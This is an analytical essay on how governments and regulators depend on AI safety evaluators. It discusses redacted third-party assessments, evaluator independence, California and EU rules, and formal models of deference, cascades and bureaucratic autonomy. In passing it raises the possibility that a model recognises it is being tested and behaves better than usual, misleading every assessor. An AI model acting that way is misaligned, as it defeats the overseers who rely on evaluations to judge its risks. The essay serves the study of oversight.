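A company can keep a lot of control over an outside assessment without a veto, as METR's assessment of 5 November shows. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings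 depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders who accept METR's conclusions therefore still defer, but to METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has no model to sell, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

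A separate problem is that AI companies may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

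By Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the managers responsible for the evaluation might not want to upset a client that is also an important supplier. METR avoids financial dependence by working unpaid, but like any evaluator it cannot do its work without access, and it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything.

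Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI is also expanding its use of outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. As long as each developer negotiates its own terms, it can choose the evaluator and how much access to give.

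### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) largely lets developers design their own risk practices. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts AI companies to design these practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies can then verify what the companies claim.

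The Act's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

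The state has fewer ways to verify developers' claims. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Act protects certain employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act does not require an outside audit or give any state office the right to test a model. A state official who doubted the CB-2 finding could check Anthropic's system card against its framework for contradictions and wait for an employee to come forward, but could not rerun the exercise.

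The Act also does not create a team that could do so. The Office of Emergency Services is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and it would have to recruit people who understand AI evaluations. One of the Carnegie report's thirteen writers now works there, but another has joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for staff with the companies it is supposed to check. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They also report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which will need people with the same skills.

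Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own teams. The Code lists chemical and biological weapons among those risks. Published in July 2025, it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission endorsed it the following month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

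It also exempts developers from using external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

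Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to qualify for the first exemption. A model counts as similarly safe only if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, and Mythos 5.2 seems more useful to biologists than Opus 5.5 was. The second exemption is more plausible in biology, where evaluators need rare expertise and tight security. But Anthropic already uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator, so it could not easily claim that no suitable evaluator exists.

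A signatory that uses an exemption must justify it in a report to the AI Office, but need not publish the full report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models, so a weak justification now carries some risk. The AI Office can therefore find out, even if the public never does, whether anyone outside Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for biological risk and, if nobody did, why not.

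## When is it reasonable to defer to the most expert body?

If the AI Office learns that nobody outside Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for biological risk, its staff will have to decide how much to trust what the company says about that risk. The minister in the opening example faced the same choice with the institute's report. Some philosophers think that people in this position should replace their own judgement with the expert's. There is a good argument for deferring this completely, even though it sounds servile.

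### The case for full deference

Joseph Raz sets two main conditions for a duty to submit to another person's judgement, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021). Under the normal justification thesis, following the authority must help people act on reasons they already have. Under the independence condition, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members who want a well-run club and have no strong feelings about water toys do better to follow the rule than to research the matter themselves.

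Once an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. Raz calls this pre-emption and compares it to a court's verdict, which the parties cannot reopen. The yacht club's members should not add the ban to their own list of pros and cons, because the board has already weighed those considerations.

The main argument for pre-emption is about error rates. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes Raz's version. Suppose an official always forms a view first, then gives the expert's view some extra weight when the two conflict. When the official sides with the expert, the official makes mistakes at the expert's rate. When the official still overrules the expert, the official makes mistakes at their own, higher rate, so they can match the expert only by never overruling.

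Suppose an institute is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a ministry about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the institute will be right on 27 of those. The ministry will be right 80% of the time if it keeps its own view in a random half of the disagreements, and 90% of the time if it always defers to the institute.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) applies Raz's idea to belief. Zagzebski argues that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other reasons. The person's own conscientious judgement that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out alone justifies this. Zagzebski meant the account to cover institutions as well as individuals, since one aim was to defend the teaching authority of bodies such as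 the Catholic Church.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats make better predictions than people. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green only 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time. An official who occasionally overrules the experts on a hunch makes the same mistake.

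### What full deference gives up

Jennifer Lackey's main objection is that a person who sets aside all other reasons cannot notice when the authority has gone wrong. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone isn't an authority after all. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can stop trusting the doctor. But Lackey points out that the advice seems absurd only because the patient already knows something about pills. To see the absurdity, the patient has to weigh that knowledge against the doctor's word, which pre-emption rules out.

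Suppose the AI institute reports that a model made no mistakes in 10,000 benefit letters. An official who has spent years on benefits appeals would find this hard to believe, and might discover that the testers had left out every letter about disability payments. A ministry that followed Zagzebski strictly would have told the official to ignore that experience.

Lackey also thinks the argument from error rates proves less than it seems to. A ministry could get the same results by treating the expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else. It could do even better by following the expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful. This is right in principle, but the ministry would have to doubt the right claims. In the example above, the ministry was right in only seven of the 34 disagreements, and it would need a way to tell which seven.

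In reply, *Preemptive Authority* defends pre-emption by arguing that some outrageous expert judgements are true and laypeople should accept them, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject a claim. It also argues that pre-emption leaves laypeople other ways to reject some of the outrageous judgements that are false. The warning seems fair for AI, because a ministry that rejected every startling finding would lose some of the most important ones. But the argument does not help the ministry much with false findings that sound ordinary.

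Deference has another drawback if the authority is later discredited. People who relied on it completely will have gathered no evidence of their own, and Lackey thinks the result could be catastrophic for their beliefs. If the institute's test turned out to be worthless, a ministry that had kept only the institute's report would have to start again, while one that had also kept records of complaints and trial runs could still make some decisions about its system.

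Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their word alongside all the other evidence, as a jury weighs an expert witness's testimony. Advisers should also be able to answer questions. One of Lackey's examples is an oncologist who relies solely on a colleague's word when telling a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The colleague is reliable and the diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist has not seen the scans and could not answer the patient's first question about them. The official who attached the institute's summary to a one-page submission was in the same position. A minister could detect this problem by asking one follow-up question.

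The adviser model is weakest in how it suggests choosing advisers. Lackey says that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly and listens well. These are good qualities, but a company with a good communications team would have them even if its evaluation were bad.

### Goldman's tests, applied to AI

Raz's argument assumes that a person already knows the authority is right more often. Placani doubts that people can usually know this, and thinks that Raz's main condition justifies only acting as if the authority were legitimate. How could a ministry tell that one evaluator is better than another?

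Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can rarely check an expert's argument directly, because they cannot tell whether its premises are true. But they can see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other has no reply. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, polished replies, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can also give. Comparing replies works for AI when evaluators disagree in public. A reader who could not test Mythos 5.2 could still see whether Anthropic had answered the LessWrong complaint about how the model behaves when it notices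 it is being tested. More often, a ministry gets one report and no opposing expert, so it has no replies to compare. The comparison is also weaker when a developer redacts the evidence that critics would have attacked.

Credentials don't yet help much in deciding which body to defer to, because they show that established experts approve of someone's methods, and AI evaluation has few methods that everyone accepts. Someone who has worked at a leading lab can probably test a model, but that experience is weak evidence that the test measures the right thing.

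Outsiders can check interests much more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies sponsoring research on more promising drugs could explain some of the gap, but a sensible reader would still want to know who paid. In AI this information is often public. For example, METR worked unpaid on Anthropic's models, while Anthropic will pay Accenture.

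A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Government AI institutes probably get more money when ministers are worried, so their staff have some incentive to overstate danger, while a developer's staff have an incentive to understate it. Agreement between an institute and a developer therefore deserves more weight than agreement between two evaluators with the same incentive.

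Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the person knows something about the subject.

Some claims about AI can be checked in this way. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break, many users will start trying to break them on the day of release. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and people who use the model for research can find out whether that judgment was right. Claims about catastrophic risk are much harder to check. If testers call a model dangerous, the developer may fix it or withhold it, and nobody sees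 what would have happened if it had been released unchanged. If they call it safe and no disaster follows, they may have been lucky.

A useful record also has to be fairly long. A ministry would need about 26 scored verdicts on average to conclude, with odds of 20 to 1, that an evaluator is right 90% of the time and not 70%. The British government says that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. That would be enough if every test had ended in a verdict that somebody could later mark right or wrong, but few tests can have produced one.

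This leaves agreement among experts, which is probably the evidence that officials use most. Goldman compares a guru with slavish followers. However many followers agree with the guru, they add nothing to the guru's own word. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let H be the claim that a model is safe, X the first evaluator's endorsement of H, and Y the second evaluator's endorsement. The strength of the combined evidence is

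P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. The last bracket is what the second evaluator adds. If that evaluator is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the bracket equals 1 and the second endorsement is worthless. This holds even if the second evaluator agrees only 40% of the time.

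Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If followers choose their guru with some skill, for example, their choice adds evidence that the guru is reliable.

The second evaluator can start from the first expert's reasons. Goldman gives credit to someone who considers those reasons, looks for flaws in them and ends up agreeing. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was closer to this than to a fresh evaluation, since METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. A ministry reading such an assessment should ask how likely METR would have been to disagree if Anthropic had been wrong.

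*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether these tests reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs. For AI evaluation, that seems too pessimistic about tests of experts' interests and about claims that users can check after release, but about right for claims about catastrophic risk.

### One expert and five reviewers

A ministry can combine evaluators' verdicts, so it may not have to choose one evaluator. Suppose an expert body and five weaker reviewers each say whether a model meets a fixed safety standard. Before testing, the model is equally likely to meet the standard or not. The expert body is right 90% of the time and each reviewer 70%. Their errors are independent, and each assessor is as likely to pass an unsafe model as to fail a safe one.

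A majority of the five reviewers is right 83.7% of the time, so a ministry that had to choose between the reviewers and the expert should pick the expert, but it can do better by using both. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved that under these conditions the best rule is a vote weighted by the logarithm of the odds that each assessor is right, ln(p / (1 − p)). The weights are logarithms because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from independent pieces of evidence, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

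The expert's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20, and each reviewer's is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If three reviewers disagree with the expert, their combined weight is 2.54, against 3.89 for the expert and the other two. If four disagree, it is 3.39 against 3.04. The ministry should therefore follow the expert unless at least four reviewers dissent.

This rule is right 92.5% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the expert alone would make 100 mistakes. The reviewers would overrule the expert about 81 times, correctly in 53 cases and wrongly in 28, which leaves 75 mistakes.

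The example shows that Raz and Lackey are both partly right. If there is no other relevant information, as Raz assumed, a single reviewer who is right 70% of the time should never overrule the expert. But several independent reviewers sometimes should, even if each is less accurate than the expert, because together they provide the outside evidence that Lackey wants people to keep.

In practice, nobody knows the assessors' true accuracy, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the original proof of the log-odds rule does not cover estimated accuracies. But a rough estimate is often good enough. For example, with these reviewers, it should take four dissenters to overrule an expert who is between 70% and about 92.7% accurate. Above that it should take all five, and above about 98.6% even five are not enough.

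The reviewers' skill is a bigger problem. If it falls below about 61%, even unanimous dissent cannot outweigh the expert. At 60%, five agreeing reviewers produce odds of 7.6 to 1, which is less than the expert's 9 to 1. Full deference is then the best policy, and the reviewers' work never changes a decision, so a finance ministry has an obvious reason to stop funding it. With a sixth reviewer at 60%, unanimous dissent would outweigh the expert again.

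### When the assessors share a mistake

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the five reviewers just read the expert's report and repeat its verdict. The panel is then right 90% of the time, the same as the expert alone. But a reader who treats the six agreeing verdicts as independent will calculate odds of about 622 to 1 that the panel is right, and so will put the chance of error at about one in 600 instead of one in ten.

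Assessors can also share an error without copying anyone. The model might recognise that it is being tested in all six assessments and behave unusually well, or all six teams might use software with the same fault. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every assessor wrong, and everything else stays the same, the best rule's accuracy falls from 92.5% to 87.9%. The expert's accuracy alone would fall to 85.5%, so the reviewers' judgments are still worth using, but adding more reviewers with the same weakness could never raise the panel's accuracy above 95%.

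The flaw does the most damage to unanimous verdicts:

| Reviewers who disagree with the expert | Chance the expert is right, with independent errors | The same, with a 5% chance of a flaw that misleads all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Because the shared flaw would mislead all six assessors, they are less trustworthy when they all agree than when one dissents. Six weak-to-good assessors rarely all reach the right answer independently, so unanimity makes the flaw a serious possibility, while a single dissent rules it out. Real flaws would usually mislead only some assessors, so the effect would be smaller, but a ministry should still find out why everyone agrees before relying on the agreement.

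Correlation has a similar effect when assessors estimate a number, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, J equally accurate assessors whose errors have correlation ρ are worth J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent assessors. With a correlation of 0.5, six assessors are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

A government could try to solve this by recruiting reviewers who have nothing in common with the expert, but those reviewers might not be very competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence and competence of a group's members are in fundamental tension. METR faced this trade-off when it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1. A ministry may be best served by reviewers who are somewhat less accurate than the best available, as long as they use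 different tests and are still well above the 61% line.

### Who should set the acceptable risk

The six-assessor example treated the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Few people would accept this for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984), the best way to combine experts' verdicts depends on the decision maker's preferences as well as the experts' competence, so somebody has to supply those preferences.

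Suppose approving a dangerous model is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one. A ministry should approve a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The expert's word alone gives odds of 9 to 1, which is not quite enough. If approving a dangerous model is only five times as bad, the expert's word is easily enough. The same test result can therefore lead to approval or rejection, and more testing would not show whether the right ratio is five or ten. The ratio depends on how much people value avoiding a rare disaster compared with what they lose through delay.

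By David Estlund's argument, the institute's staff would not be entitled to impose this ratio even if their opinions about it were thoughtful and correct. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including some who are mistaken about the issue, could accept the claim to expertise.

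One reason people might reject the claim is that experts may share traits that narrow their moral outlook. Estlund was writing about economists and college graduates, but AI evaluators are an even smaller group, and many of them used to work for the companies whose models they test. A benefits claimant could reasonably suspect that this affects how much risk evaluators think other people should bear. On Estlund's view, the suspicion counts against the evaluators' authority even if it is false.

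In the same Cato Unbound (2006) exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test looks close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would be fatal to democracy too. These are serious problems for a general theory of who should rule, especially as Estlund has yet to work out which views count as "reasonable".

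The arguments for deference are weaker when the question is where to set a risk threshold. Caplan's answer works only for people who do know best, and skill at testing a model's safeguards is not evidence of skill at deciding how much delay to accept to save lives. Raz's theory sets a similar limit. An authority's directives replace people's own judgment only on matters within its jurisdiction, and the independence condition excludes matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves. A minister could therefore accept Raz's whole argument and defer completely to the institute about what the model does, but still refuse to let it decide how much delay is acceptable for each life saved.

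In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that the question of what makes someone boss can have a satisfactory answer, as long as the answer is something other than knowledge. The NSA's Director has an answer for the cyber threshold, because a presidential order assigned the job. AISI has no such mandate and does not claim one. Anthropic wrote its own biology thresholds, and its best answer is probably that no government had written any for it.

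Measurement is harder to separate from the threshold when the threshold is in words, like Anthropic's CB-2. If a minister adopted that wording, the testers would still have to decide how much help counts as replacing a rare specialist, and their attitude to risk would affect the answer. They could limit that effect by reporting what they would conclude under several ratios, such as five, ten and a hundred, and letting the minister pick one.

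## How does deference become authority that nobody granted?

A minister who sets the tolerable level of risk and leaves an institute to measure the risk has given it a limited job. The institute can still end up making most of the decisions, even if nobody changes the law or wants this. How far this goes depends largely on how much the minister's own staff know, as Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model shows.

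### Who decides when one side knows more

The model has a principal, who holds the legal right to choose a project, and an agent, who proposes one. Here the ministry is the principal and the institute is the agent. With probability E, the ministry learns enough to judge the options itself, and it picks the one it likes best, whatever the institute proposed. With probability e, the institute learns enough to make a proposal. If the institute has a proposal and the ministry knows nothing, the ministry adopts it rather than risk picking something worse. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead.

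The institute therefore decides a share (1 − E)e of all cases. Suppose e is 0.9. If E is 0.5, the ministry decides 50% of cases on its own knowledge, the institute decides 45%, and the other 5% remain undecided. If E falls to 0.1, the institute's share rises to 81%, although the law has not changed. The ministry does not necessarily regret all of those decisions, since it would often have chosen the same option if it had known more.

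Many governments have already separated expertise from legal power in this way. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something equivalent, but none of these bodies is assigned to monitor breaches of AI prohibitions. Where the rules name an independent monitor, it is always an existing body with another purpose, such as a court, a police force or a procurement ministry.

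E is partly the ministry's choice. Learning takes time and money, and the ministry stops when a little more certainty would cost more than it is worth. In the model, this happens when

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where B is what the ministry gains from its best option, α is the fraction of B it expects from following the institute's proposal, and g′(E) is the cost of slightly raising E. The left side gets smaller as the institute becomes more competent or its goals come closer to the ministry's. A good institute therefore gives the ministry less reason to learn anything.

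For example, suppose the ministry's total cost of learning is BE²/2, so that E = 1 − αe. If e is 0.9, a ministry that expects five-ninths of the possible gain from the institute's proposals will set E at 0.5, while one that expects all of it will set E at 0.1. Greater trust alone therefore raises the institute's share from 45% to 81%. If that trust is misplaced, the ministry will be slow to find out because it now makes little effort to learn for itself.

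Outsiders can't observe E directly. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules the agent, but they warn that agents hold back proposals they expect to be refused. A well-informed principal may also let small matters go to encourage agents, so a low count doesn't prove that the principal is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom interested parties try to persuade. If developers spend more time trying to persuade the institute's testers than trying to persuade the minister who signs, the testers probably make the decisions.

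### What keeps a ministry uninformed

A ministry that stops learning because the institute is good is free-riding on the institute's work, which may be sensible. The problem gets worse when several bodies that rely on the institute share the benefits of checking. Aghion and Tirole consider a group of equal partners who all benefit if any one of them becomes informed. Each partner bears the full burden of its own investigation and hopes that another will do the work. With the cost curve above, a single ministry would be informed 50% of the time. If two ministries share the benefit, the chance that at least one is informed falls to 36%, and with five ministries it falls to 32%.

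More checkers help when each can learn a little with almost no effort but can't learn much more by working harder. If five departments each had an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, at least one would notice it 41% of the time. So it makes sense to ask every department to compare version numbers, but to make one department responsible for an expensive test.

If a ministry were free-riding on the institute, its spending on its own evaluations would fall after the institute started work, and would fall most for the risks that the institute covers. If spending fell equally for all risks, general cuts would be a better explanation.

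Workload and deadlines also lower E. An official who could be informed half the time about one AI system could, with the same total effort, be informed only a tenth of the time about each of five. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, and may not check at all if it trusts the agent enough. They compare this to outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. A ministry that first hears about a test when it receives the final report has the same problem.

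If the institute hires the ministry's only machine-learning engineer, the institute's tests may improve slightly while the ministry loses most of its ability to question them. This can happen without anyone making a bad decision, since the engineer may well do more useful work at the institute. Personnel records would show how many technical staff had moved and whether the ministry had replaced them.

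Exclusive access can keep even a well-staffed ministry uninformed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes AISI's testing before release as "a level of operational access that no other independent body has achieved". That description now seems too strong, since METR also tested several Claude models before their release this year. But a ministry without early access cannot repeat AISI's tests until the model is public, which is too late to inform any decision about its release. AISI's loss of early access in September provides a way to test how much this matters. If its influence comes mainly from access, ministers should have relied on it less for the models it couldn't test early.

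Secrecy is harder to interpret because an institute can have good reasons for it. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can give the principal information that makes the principal's investigation easier. Sharing it raises E, so the principal decides more cases. In each of those cases, the agent gets a fraction β of what its favourite option would give it. If the principal stays uninformed, the agent gets its favourite option with probability e. The agent therefore gains from sharing only if β is greater than e.

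With e at 0.9, the institute would share only if the ministry's choices gave it more than 90% of what it wanted. The more competent the institute is, the more closely its goals must match the ministry's before it will help the ministry check its work. In this model, an agent with the legal right to decide would always gain from sharing, because the principal could not overrule it. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in a more realistic model.

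AISI says it keeps its test questions secret to stop developers training models on them. That reason would not justify withholding the questions from security-cleared officials in the ministry. If an institute refused to show its methods even to those officials, its claim to be only protecting the tests would be harder to believe.

A ministry could have staff, access and documents and still depend on the institute to decide what to measure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributing material to an evaluation from setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the answers. It covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated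 test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, including its main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. They also found the opposite arrangement in the joint exercises, where an organisation runs tests that others designed, and give the EU AI Office as an example. This is more worrying for formal authority because the Office has legal powers that most institutes lack. If it came to depend on other people's tests, their choices could affect which developers it investigates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that if the benchmark is too easy or the developer has seen the questions, a regulator may approve a system whose risks are quite different from those its score implies.

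A regulator's dependence on the institute's vocabulary would be visible in its decisions. If a welfare regulator sorted every risk into the institute's categories, and none of them covered wrong benefit payments, it would probably be letting the institute decide which risks it examines. A regulator that used the institute's software to test for wrong payments would still be deciding that for itself.

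### A chain of regulators

Besides deferring to experts, regulators can end up following each other, even when no regulator knows much. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an informational cascade, in which someone's decision no longer depends on their own evidence because other people's earlier decisions seem to outweigh it.

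Suppose several regulators decide in turn whether to approve a model. Each runs its own small test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Before any tests, approval and refusal are equally likely to be correct, and a regulator whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose also that the model is unsafe.

1. The first regulator's test wrongly comes out favourable, so it approves the model.
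2. The second regulator's test is unfavourable. It can infer the first regulator's result from the approval, so it has one result on each side. It tosses a coin and approves.
3. The third regulator's test is also unfavourable. It knows that the first test was favourable and thinks the second probably was too. The odds still favour approval by about 1.3 to 1, so it approves.
4. The fourth regulator realises that the third would have approved whatever its test had shown. The third approval therefore tells it nothing, and it is in the same position as the third regulator was. It approves, and so does every regulator after it.

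A hundred approvals could follow from one misleading test and a coin toss, even if no regulator was lazy or irrational. With these numbers, the chain reaches the wrong decision about 25% of the time, however long it gets. If eleven regulators shared their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

If the expert in the earlier six-assessor example announced a verdict first and the five reviewers then voted one at a time, all five would copy it, and the panel would do no better than the expert alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a slightly better-informed leader can even be worse for most of the followers than a less informed one, because the second person defers to the better-informed leader. After a less informed leader, the second person relies on their own evidence, which gives later people more to learn from. They suggest that it may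 be better for the least informed to decide first, but find it hard to imagine this happening spontaneously.

Cascades are easy to break because they depend on little evidence. A new public test, even one weaker than any one regulator's own test, can be enough to make the next regulator use its own results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where growers began planting a hybrid corn with three times the yield. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after villagers decided that it tasted worse.

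The theory poorly describes regulators who read each other's evidence, as AI institutes sometimes can. Cascades are also much less likely when people reveal more than a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's result that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. An institute that published its estimated probability of serious harm would therefore give other regulators much more information than one that published only a pass.

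Identifying a cascade in AI oversight would require the regulators' files. In a cascade, they would contain unfavourable results from a regulator's own tests, followed by an approval that cited other regulators' approvals. If most regulators' own tests had supported approval, their agreement would be real evidence that the model was safe.

### Power that comes from a reputation

A better-informed minister could still lose control to an expert body. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) describes how Gifford Pinchot, chief forester at the US Department of Agriculture, won control of the nation's forest reserves despite opposition from Joe Cannon, the Speaker of the House. Pinchot wanted the reserves moved to his department so that he could manage them more strictly. Cannon knew this and had attacked the plan on the House floor, but Congress approved the transfer in 1905.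 Pinchot then charged user fees that the act did not mention.

Cannon had enough information, but Pinchot had persuaded much of the press that his bureau had unmatched expertise in forestry, and he had the support of groups as different as ranchers' organisations and the Sierra Club. Carpenter calls this bureaucratic autonomy, in which officials do what they want and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else. He argues that to gain it, an agency needs to be known for something politicians cannot get elsewhere and to have supporters from many parts of politics.

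Formal powers alone do not make an agency strong. Carpenter considers the Interior Department perhaps the weakest agency in American government in the same period, even though it distributed billions of dollars in veterans' pensions and managed huge areas of public land.

Carpenter and Krause (2011), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs that a network of audiences holds about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. Carpenter applied the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US. In a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*, he divided the agency's power into three kinds. Directive power lets it order companies to do things. Gatekeeping power comes from its right to reject a drug, and this power has an effect even when the agency does nothing,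 because companies abandon drugs they expect it to reject. Conceptual power is its ability to shape the methods and vocabulary that everyone else uses, such as the three phases of clinical trials.

AISI has no directive power and no right to block a model. It could still gain conceptual power, since other institutes use its software and ministers repeat its descriptions of risk. It could even gain something like gatekeeping power if companies dropped plans for fear of a bad report. OpenAI fixed the flaws AISI found in GPT-5, but this is weak evidence of such power, since a company may fix a flaw simply because it agrees that the flaw is dangerous.

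AISI's history does not look much like Pinchot's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created the institute without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months. An agency with autonomy in Carpenter's sense could probably have resisted this. AISI has more influential supporters now, but Burnham's use of its letter doesn't show that it has become autonomous, since he was already planning to act on AI. Better evidence of autonomy would be a prime minister who publicly wanted to relax the rules, understood AISI's objections, and gave way because contradicting the institute would have been too politically damaging.

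How to limit an expert body's power depends on why others defer to it. If a ministry defers because it knows too little, hiring technical staff will help. If it defers because voters and the press trust the body more than the minister, new staff won't change much unless the public trusts them too.

### When a promise to defer is worth making

In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) give a reason why a government might want to defer. A majority of the US House of Representatives often gives up its power to amend a committee's bill, so that members can only accept or reject it. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that committee members have little reason to study a difficult subject if everyone else can rewrite their proposals. A promise not to amend them can make the effort worthwhile.

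In their model, the House wants an outcome of 0 and the committee wants a slightly different one, say 0.1. The outcome is the policy they choose plus an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wanted. The committee can pay to learn the unknown amount. Their formulas give these results, assuming that the existing policy is the one the House would choose without expert advice:

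| Arrangement | Average loss to the House | Most the committee would pay to become expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody becomes expert | 0.083 | Not applicable |
| The committee becomes expert and the House can amend | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| The committee becomes expert and the House can only accept or reject | 0.015 | 0.088 |

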